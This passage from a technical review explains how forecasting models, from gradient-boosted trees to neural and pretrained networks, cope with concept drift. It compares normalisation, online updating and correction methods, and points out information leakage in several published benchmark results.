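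The models were gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Liu and colleagues fitted them to the first 1,650 observations, forecast the remaining 350 one step at a time, and refitted every 50 steps. They also tried trees that gave recent observations more weight, and three standard statistical methods. The table shows the average typical error for some of these models.

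| Method | Sudden | Incremental | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, all data | 0.924 | 0.871 | 1.304 |
| Trees, last 200 observations | 0.784 | 0.694 | 0.907 |
| Trees, all data, exponential weights | 0.738 | 0.624 | 1.029 |
| Autoregression with five past values, all data | 0.552 | 0.564 | 0.864 |
| Exponential smoothing, last 200 observations | 0.553 | 0.587 | 0.785 |
| Error contribution weighting | 0.581 | 0.554 | 0.772 |
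| Gradient descent weighting | 0.406 | 0.363 | 0.717 |

Gradient descent weighting had the lowest error for every type of drift. Part of its advantage may be that its weights needn't add up to 1, so it can push the combined forecast above or below both models' forecasts, much as an intercept correction does. Error contribution weights always add up to 1, so they can't raise the combined forecast above both models' forecasts when both are too low.

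After sudden drift, a plain autoregression fitted to all the data, with no protection against drift, had a lower error than every version of the trees on their own. It also slightly beat error contribution weighting.

It is also unclear how much the relation changed. Liu and colleagues describe both halves of each series as draws from the same autoregressive process, with different starting values. If the coefficients were the same, a sudden switch would disturb only the few forecasts after it that still use earlier values, and the old data would remain valid. An autoregression fitted to more than 1,600 observations should then be very hard to beat, yet gradient descent weighting had 26% lower error. Either the two halves differed more than the description suggests, or the methods were not forecasting under the same conditions. The results are a reason to try this weighting on real data,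 but they are weak evidence of how much it would improve accuracy there.

### How often to refit

How much frequent refitting helps after a shift depends on which data the model is refitted to. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, trees refitted to all the data every 50 steps had the highest error of the 14 methods for every type of drift.

Without drift, refitting often improves accuracy very little. A model with ten coefficients fitted to a year of daily data has an extra error of about (10/365)σ², or 0.027σ², where σ² is the noise variance. Refitting it with three more months of data reduces that error by about 0.005σ².

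When the level does drift, waiting to refit increases the forecast error. In the local-level model, the level takes a random step with variance qσ² each period. If the forecaster refits every n periods and keeps the estimated level fixed in between, the level moves by up to n − 1 extra steps, which adds q(n − 1)/2 × σ² to the MSFE on average. The table shows the increase relative to updating every day with the best discount.

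| Drift per day, q | Refit weekly | Refit every 30 days | Refit every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 13% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 106% | 325% |

When drift is slow, a model refitted every three months is nearly as accurate as one updated daily, but even weekly refitting is too infrequent if drift is fast.

The table is for forecasts that are not adjusted between refits. If the forecaster corrects them each day by a discounted average of recent errors, with the discount suited to q, the corrected forecasts follow the level as closely as they would with daily refitting. Refitting then matters only for changes in the other coefficients, such as the effect of temperature. These often take months of data to estimate, so a forecaster can correct the level every day with almost no computation and refit the whole model a few times a year.

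## Do neural forecasting models cope with drift?

Neural forecasting models often have around a million weights, far too many to re-estimate from the few observations that follow a shift. Researchers have therefore tried to remove shifts in level from the model's inputs, to adjust the weights slightly as outcomes arrive, or to freeze them and train a small correction on top.

### Rescaling every lookback window

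A popular remedy is *reversible instance normalisation* (RevIN), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2021. It wraps the network in four steps:

1. Compute the mean m and the standard deviation s of the lookback window.
2. Subtract m from every value in the window and divide by s.
3. Run the network on the result.
4. Multiply the network's output by s and add m.

Suppose the town's network uses a four-day window, and demand with the temperature effect removed was 97, 103, 97 and 103 MW. Then m is 100 and s is 3, so the network receives −1, 1, −1 and 1. If it has learned that the series alternates, it outputs −1, which step 4 turns into a forecast of 97 MW. Once the data centre has run for four days, the window holds 107, 113, 107 and 113 MW. Now m is 110 and s is still 3, so the network receives the same input. It outputs −1 again, and step 4 gives the correct forecast of 107 MW without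 any change to the weights.

The method works less well while the window holds values from both before and after the shift. Two days after the opening, the window holds 97, 103, 107 and 113, so m is 105 and s is 5.8. The network receives −1.4, −0.3, 0.3 and 1.4, which looks like a steady climb. If it outputs 0, the forecast is 105 MW, 5 MW below the new level. With the common lookback of 96 steps, m takes 96 steps to fully reflect the new level, although a network can give more weight to the latest values.

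The earlier autoregressive example shows why this helps. The old model there kept pulling forecasts back to the old mean of 10. A normalised linear model with the same coefficient of 0.8 instead forecasts

m + 0.8 (y(T) − m).

The spread s cancels out, and the forecast is now pulled towards the mean of the lookback window. Once the series has settled at 15 and the window holds only new values, the forecast is unbiased at every horizon. It is almost the same as the forecast after an intercept correction by the average error over the window.

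This again adds noise, because m is only an estimate of the true mean. With a lookback of 96 and no shift, the noise adds about 0.01σ² to the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) one step ahead and about 0.26σ² at long horizons, where the unavoidable variance is 2.8σ². The network also loses information about whether a series is unusually high or low compared with its long-run mean.

Removing a series' level before forecasting improves accuracy when the level wanders and reduces it when the level carries information. Soriano and colleagues report results for a plain linear forecaster and for NLinear, a version that subtracts the last value of the input window and adds it back to the forecast. NLinear cut the average squared error from 1.228 to 0.659 on exchange rates and from 0.562 to 0.402 on one hourly electricity-transformer series, but raised it from 0.624 to 0.671 on a second hourly transformer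 series and from 0.602 to 0.637 on weather data.

### When the effect of a predictor changes

Suppose the town has six hours of sunshine on an average day, with a standard deviation of two hours, and each extra hour adds 2 MW of demand through air conditioning. Then residents install rooftop solar panels. Average demand on the grid falls from 140 to 130 MW, and each extra hour of sunshine now lowers demand by 2 MW. Ignoring noise, the standard deviation of demand is 4 MW in both periods.

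The normalised network adjusts to the lower average. But for a day with nine hours of sunshine, it receives +1.5 for sunshine and outputs +1.5 for demand, as it learned to do before the solar panels were installed. It forecasts 130 + 1.5 × 4 = 136 MW, and actual demand is 124 MW. The means and spreads of the two series don't show that the relationship between sunshine and demand has changed sign.

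Dividing by the spread can happen to correct a change in slope. In the tilted relation, where the effect of temperature grew from 2 to 3 MW per degree, the spread of demand rises from 20 to 30 MW. For a 30 °C day, one standard deviation above the average, the network still outputs +1, and the forecast is correct at 140 + 30 = 170 MW. This works only because temperature is the sole driver of demand. If demand also varied with the day of the week, the larger spread would inflate the unchanged weekday effect and only partly correct the temperature effect.

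### ShifTS and the surrogate predictor

Zhao and colleagues presented ShifTS at ICLR 2026 to handle the drift that normalisation misses. They observe that a predictor's past values are often not enough to forecast the target. For example, next week's demand depends on next week's temperature, so a network that receives only last week's temperature has to learn an unstable link between that temperature and next week's demand. But the future temperature is unknown when the forecast is made, and predicting all of it may be as hard as predicting demand.

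ShifTS therefore tries to predict only the useful part. During training, it works as follows:

1. It normalises the predictors and the target.
2. It joins the past and future values of each predictor and cuts them into overlapping slices, each as long as the horizon. With a 14-day lookback and a 7-day horizon, there are 15 slices, from the oldest week in the window to the coming week.
3. It learns a weight for each slice, sets the below-average weights to zero, and adds up the weighted slices. The result is the *surrogate predictor*.
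4. It trains the network to forecast both the target and the surrogate from past data alone. A small extra network converts the forecast surrogate into an adjustment to the target forecast.
5. It reverses the normalisation.

Zhao and colleagues describe the slices with high weights as patterns whose link to the target stays the same over time. The weights stay fixed after training, so the method can use links that held throughout the training data but cannot follow a link that changes later. In the published algorithm, the weights affect only the error in forecasting the surrogate. That would favour slices that are easy to predict over slices that help to predict the target, although the code that produced the results may differ.

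The experiments used weekly US influenza-like illness, daily exchange rates and four series of electricity-transformer readings. The table shows the squared error, averaged over four horizons, for Crossformer, a neural network with no built-in normalisation.

| Method | Influenza | Exchange rates | Transformer 1 | Transformer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossformer alone | 3.705 | 0.819 | 0.254 | 0.937 |
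| With EIIL, a general method for concept drift | 2.036 | 0.822 | 0.212 | 1.122 |
| With RevIN | 0.815 | 0.475 | 0.085 | 0.205 |
| With SAN, which normalises short slices separately | 0.757 | 0.415 | 0.088 | 0.199 |
| With ShifTS (RevIN and the surrogate) | 0.668 | 0.470 | 0.076 | 0.194 |

Normalisation accounted for 95 to 99% of the total reduction in error on each dataset. The surrogate cut the error remaining after RevIN by 18% on influenza, 11% and 5% on the transformer series, and 1% on exchange rates. On exchange rates, a better normalisation method helped more than the surrogate, since SAN alone had a lower error than ShifTS. Combining SAN with the surrogate lowered the error from 0.415 to 0.407.

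Newer networks such as PatchTST and iTransformer already normalise their inputs, so ShifTS has less to fix. With iTransformer, ShifTS cut the error by 14% on influenza, 15% on exchange rates and about 5% on the transformer series. Part of this improvement may come from replacing the built-in normalisation with RevIN. However, in an ablation on exchange rates 96 days ahead, Zhao and colleagues found that the surrogate contributed more than this replacement for PatchTST and iTransformer, but normalisation contributed more for Crossformer.

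These gains may not be evidence that ShifTS copes with drift. It helped most where the future values of the predictors carried the most information about the future target, and a method that makes better use of predictors should also help on a stable series. Zhao and colleagues left out the standard traffic, electricity and weather datasets because they are strongly periodic and nearly stationary, but a comparison with those datasets could have shown whether the surrogate helps more under drift.

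### Updating the network as outcomes arrive

ShifTS keeps its weights fixed after training. In *online updating*, the network takes a small training step whenever new outcomes arrive, much as exponential smoothing moves a level towards each new observation. *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Pham et al., 2023) introduced FSNet for this purpose, which adds a small adapter to each layer so that individual layers can adjust quickly, and a memory for recalling patterns that return. OneNet, from the same year, combines two forecasters, one for patterns over time and one for links between series, and weights them according to their recent errors.

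Both methods appeared to work very well, but their published code updated the network on outcomes that a forecaster would not yet have. Suppose the town's forecaster predicts days 101 to 107 at the end of day 100. The latest forecast whose outcomes are all known was made on day 93 and covers days 94 to 100. The code instead updated on the forecast from day 99, which covers days 100 to 106. The outcomes for days 101 to 106 are still in the future, and they are six of the seven values that the network is about to forecast. At a horizon of 96 steps, the network has already trained on 95 of the 96 values it is about to forecast.

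*Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage* (Lau, Shao and Yeung, 2025) describes the same fault differently. If the present is taken to be the time of the latest outcome used for updating, the network uses no future data, but all but one of the steps it "forecasts" have already happened.

*Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Zhao and Shen, 2024) measured the effect by running the same networks with and without the leak. The table gives squared errors at a horizon of 96 steps, which are comparable only within a row.

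| Dataset | OneNet, with leak | OneNet, no leak | PatchTST, with leak | PatchTST, no leak | PatchTST, never updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, hourly | 0.993 | 8.257 | 4.367 | 5.770 | 6.178 |
| Transformer, 15-minute | 0.189 | 1.040 | 0.236 | 0.674 | 0.769 |
| Weather | 0.415 | 1.484 | 0.547 | 1.261 | 1.311 |
| Electricity use | 3.089 | 15.932 | 5.602 | 5.791 | 6.042 |
| Road traffic | 0.438 | 0.591 | 0.348 | 0.398 | 0.403 |

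OneNet beat PatchTST on four of the five datasets with the leak, but without it OneNet was worse on all five, and worse even than a PatchTST model that had not been updated. Removing the leak roughly doubled the error on average over three networks, five datasets and three horizons.

With the leak, PatchTST's error on the 15-minute electricity-transformer data fell from 0.245 at 24 steps to 0.240 at 48 and 0.236 at 96. This was a warning sign, because forecasts normally get worse at longer horizons. Without the leak, the errors were 0.455, 0.598 and 0.674.

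Zhao and Shen interpret the gap as drift between the latest usable training case and the forecast. But the gap must overstate the drift, because a network trained on the answers also learns their noise, which no forecaster could predict even if the relation never changed.

### What the leak-free methods gain

When a model trains only on outcomes that have already been observed, its updates always lag behind the drift. In the town, the data centre opens on day 91. At the end of day 95, the latest complete training case for a seven-day forecast pairs inputs up to day 88 with outcomes for days 89 to 95. Training on this case pushes the network towards forecasting a jump after ordinary days. If the network also normalises its inputs, it may forecast a further jump once the window mean has reached 110 MW. Yet the lookback window on day 95 already contains five days at the new level.

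Zhao and Shen's method, PROCEED, uses the lookback window to bridge this gap. It first takes an ordinary training step on the latest complete case. Two small encoders then summarise that case and the current lookback window, and the difference between the summaries estimates the drift since that case. Another small network turns this difference into factors that rescale the forecaster's weights for one forecast only. PROCEED learns which factors suit which difference by training on pairs of past cases in shuffled order. It can respond only to changes that already affect the data in the lookback window.

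Lau and colleagues' method, DSOF, uses incomplete outcomes instead. A main network produces a rough forecast and a small network corrects it. A "slow stream" trains both networks on recent cases with complete outcomes. A "fast stream" trains only the small network, as soon as a single new outcome arrives, and fills in the remaining steps of the horizon with the main network's forecasts. Later steps get less weight because those forecasts are less reliable.

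*Unmix Drift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods without the leak and adds a new variant of PROCEED that splits the two summaries into components, compares the matching components and then combines the differences. The table shows the reduction in squared error relative to never updating, calculated from the published errors and averaged over the five datasets and horizons of 24, 48 and 96 steps.

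| Method | PatchTST | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training steps | 8% | 9% |
| PROCEED, Zhao and Shen's results | 12% | 15% |
| PROCEED, Li and colleagues' results | 9% | 15% |
| Unmix Drift | 12% | 16% |

A gain remains after the correction, but more than half of it comes from plain training steps. The gain also varies by dataset and model. With PatchTST, plain updating cut the error by 7 to 27% on the transformer data and by at most about 4% on weather, electricity and traffic. Zhao and Shen's headline reduction of 21.9% also covers an older convolutional network. That network failed on electricity use without updating, with an error of 57.8 at 24 steps against 4.2 for PatchTST, so there was much more error to remove.

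It is unclear which method is most accurate. Li and colleagues report that Unmix Drift has a lower error than PROCEED in 44 of 45 settings, by 2.7% on average. Compared with the errors that Zhao and Shen published for PROCEED, Unmix Drift's error is lower in only 28 of the 45. The largest reported margin, 12% on traffic data with the convolutional network, depends on a PROCEED error of 0.574. The same error is printed for DSOF in that setting, and the two methods' errors also match at the other two traffic horizons, which suggests a copying mistake. With the 0.511 that Zhao and Shen reported for PROCEED, the margin would be about 1%.

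Lau and colleagues found that DSOF improved forecasts across their datasets, but in Li and colleagues' comparison it did worse than never updating in 25 of 30 settings with PatchTST and iTransformer. Li and colleagues are a rival team, and their configuration may not suit DSOF. Still, *Act Now* (2024), which identifies the same leak, also warns that online updating may damage forecasts once the leak is removed.

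### Do the benchmarks contain drift?

Part of the gain from updating may have nothing to do with drift. Zhao and Shen trained each network on the first 20% of a series, used the next 5% for validation and tested on the remaining 75%. By the end of the test, a network that keeps learning has trained on several times as much data as a frozen one, which would help even if the relation never changed.

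Soriano and colleagues found almost no gain from updating a neural forecaster. They used 45% of each series for training, froze a network called SiMBA and attached a small trainable adapter to its output layer. One version updated the adapter at every step. The other, Black-Mamba, kept a running sum of errors, like a CUSUM but with older errors counting less, and updated the adapter only when the sum passed a threshold. On seven of eight real datasets, the frozen network and both updated versions had the same squared error to three decimals. On the eighth, exchange rates, the error was 0.761 for both the frozen network and Black-Mamba, and 0.766 for constant updating.

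Updating greatly reduced forecasting error on artificial series with built-in drift. In a series that switched between regimes, constant updating cut the error from 1.912 to 0.562, and Black-Mamba cut it to 0.564. Over seven artificial series, Black-Mamba kept 98.9% of the gain from constant updating with about half as many updates. Soriano and colleagues caution that artificial drift is dense and easy to learn, which favours constant updating. In exchange-rate forecasts 720 days ahead, constant updating was 1.8% worse than Black-Mamba, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.056).

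The contrast fits Soriano and colleagues' finding that only two of the eight datasets, exchange rates and traffic, contain material drift. Researchers disagree about traffic, which Zhao and colleagues excluded for being nearly stationary. They judged largely by how regular the series looks, whereas Soriano and colleagues asked what drift remains after conditioning on the inputs. Four of the six datasets in the ShifTS experiments are electricity-transformer series in which Soriano and colleagues found no material drift.

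Exchange rates are also a poor test because they are hard to predict from their own past, so a method can reduce its error by staying close to the latest value. NLinear, which does little more than that, had a lower error (0.659) than SiMBA with or without updating. The benchmarks have no record of whether or when the relation changed, so a lower average error can't show whether a method recovered faster after a shift or was more accurate throughout.

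### Correcting a frozen network

Influenza offers a clearer break, because the pandemic disrupted the usual pattern of illness. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* trains networks on US data from 2009 to 2020 and tests them on 2021 to 2026. Its method, OMPB, never changes the main network. If z is that network's forecast for all H steps of the horizon, the final forecast is

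ŷ = z + g (zW + b).

The vector b holds one adjustment for each step, W lets the adjustment depend on the forecast, and g is a gate between 0 and 1. When W is zero, this is a partial intercept correction with a separate value for each step ahead. The correction has about 2,400 weights at a horizon of 48 weeks, and OMPB updates only these weights and the gate as new outcomes arrive. Before each update, it draws several versions of the correction and compares how much their forecasts differ on recent inputs with how much they differ on the training data. Two penalties discourage large changes, one based on this comparison and one on the distance from the starting values.

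The table shows squared errors for GPT4TS, a forecaster built on a pretrained language model.

| Horizon | Frozen, before the pandemic | Frozen, 2021–2026 | PROCEED, 2021–2026 | OMPB, 2021–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 weeks | 2.39 | 4.74 | 16.68 | 3.39 |
| 48 weeks | 1.98 | 4.22 | 10.70 | 2.64 |
| 72 weeks | 2.19 | 5.03 | 13.93 | 2.91 |

The frozen network's error roughly doubled after the break. OMPB cut that error by 29 to 42%, reversing 58 to 75% of the increase. PROCEED, which adjusts the whole network, produced much worse forecasts than the frozen network. Letting OMPB also update the last layer of the main network raised its error at 48 weeks from 2.64 to 6.89. This is consistent with correcting a level working better than refitting a whole regression when there are few new observations.

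The size of OMPB's gain is less certain, because the main experiments make outcomes available one step after the forecast. A 24-week forecast can't be fully checked until 24 weeks later, so unless the test forecasts were a full horizon apart, the updates used outcomes up to 23 weeks early. This is the leak described above. The results with a convolutional network show the same warning sign, with an error of 6.39 at 24 weeks but only 1.83 at 48 and 2.14 at 72. The horizons cover somewhat different test cases, which could explain part of this. The comparison with PROCEED is less affected, because both methods used the same timing.

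The gate protects the main forecast when little has changed, but it slows the correction after a large break. At 24 weeks in the pandemic period, removing the gate lowered the error from 3.39 to 2.80.

### Large pretrained models

Some forecasting models, such as Chronos-2 (released in 2025), learn from a large and varied collection of series and then forecast a new one without further training. Their weights aren't fitted to the town's past, so they have no old relation to unlearn. The town's old observations can mislead them only through the lookback window, so choosing how much history to supply is much like choosing an estimation window. If the training data included many level shifts, the models may also have learned how series tend to behave after one.

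Zhao and colleagues think that training at this scale may make models more robust to shifts, but they note that most of these models forecast each series from its own past. A model without temperature as an input can't represent a change in the effect of temperature, and can at best follow the resulting change in level. Chronos-2 accepts outside predictors. In principle, it could infer from recent pairs of sunshine and demand that sunshine now lowers the town's demand, which a normalised network that had learned a fixed relationship between the two would miss.

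The evidence above does not establish whether it does. Zhao and colleagues did not test Chronos-2, and the leak-free comparisons by Zhao and Shen and by Li and colleagues used networks trained on one dataset at a time. GPT4TS is only a partial substitute because, although its language model learned from text, its forecasting layers learned from influenza data from before the pandemic, so it had an old relation to unlearn.

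There is better evidence that pretrained models benefit from recent feedback. *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) notes that forecasters usually leave these models fixed once they are in use. Its method, AdapTS, uses new outcomes to correct the models' forecasts, which improved accuracy in every experiment. ECHO, the retrieval method described earlier, also reduced the errors of models trained on many kinds of series. But such a correction helps whenever a general model fits a particular series imperfectly, whether or not the series has changed. To attribute the gain to drift, researchers would have to compare the correction's benefit before and after a known break.
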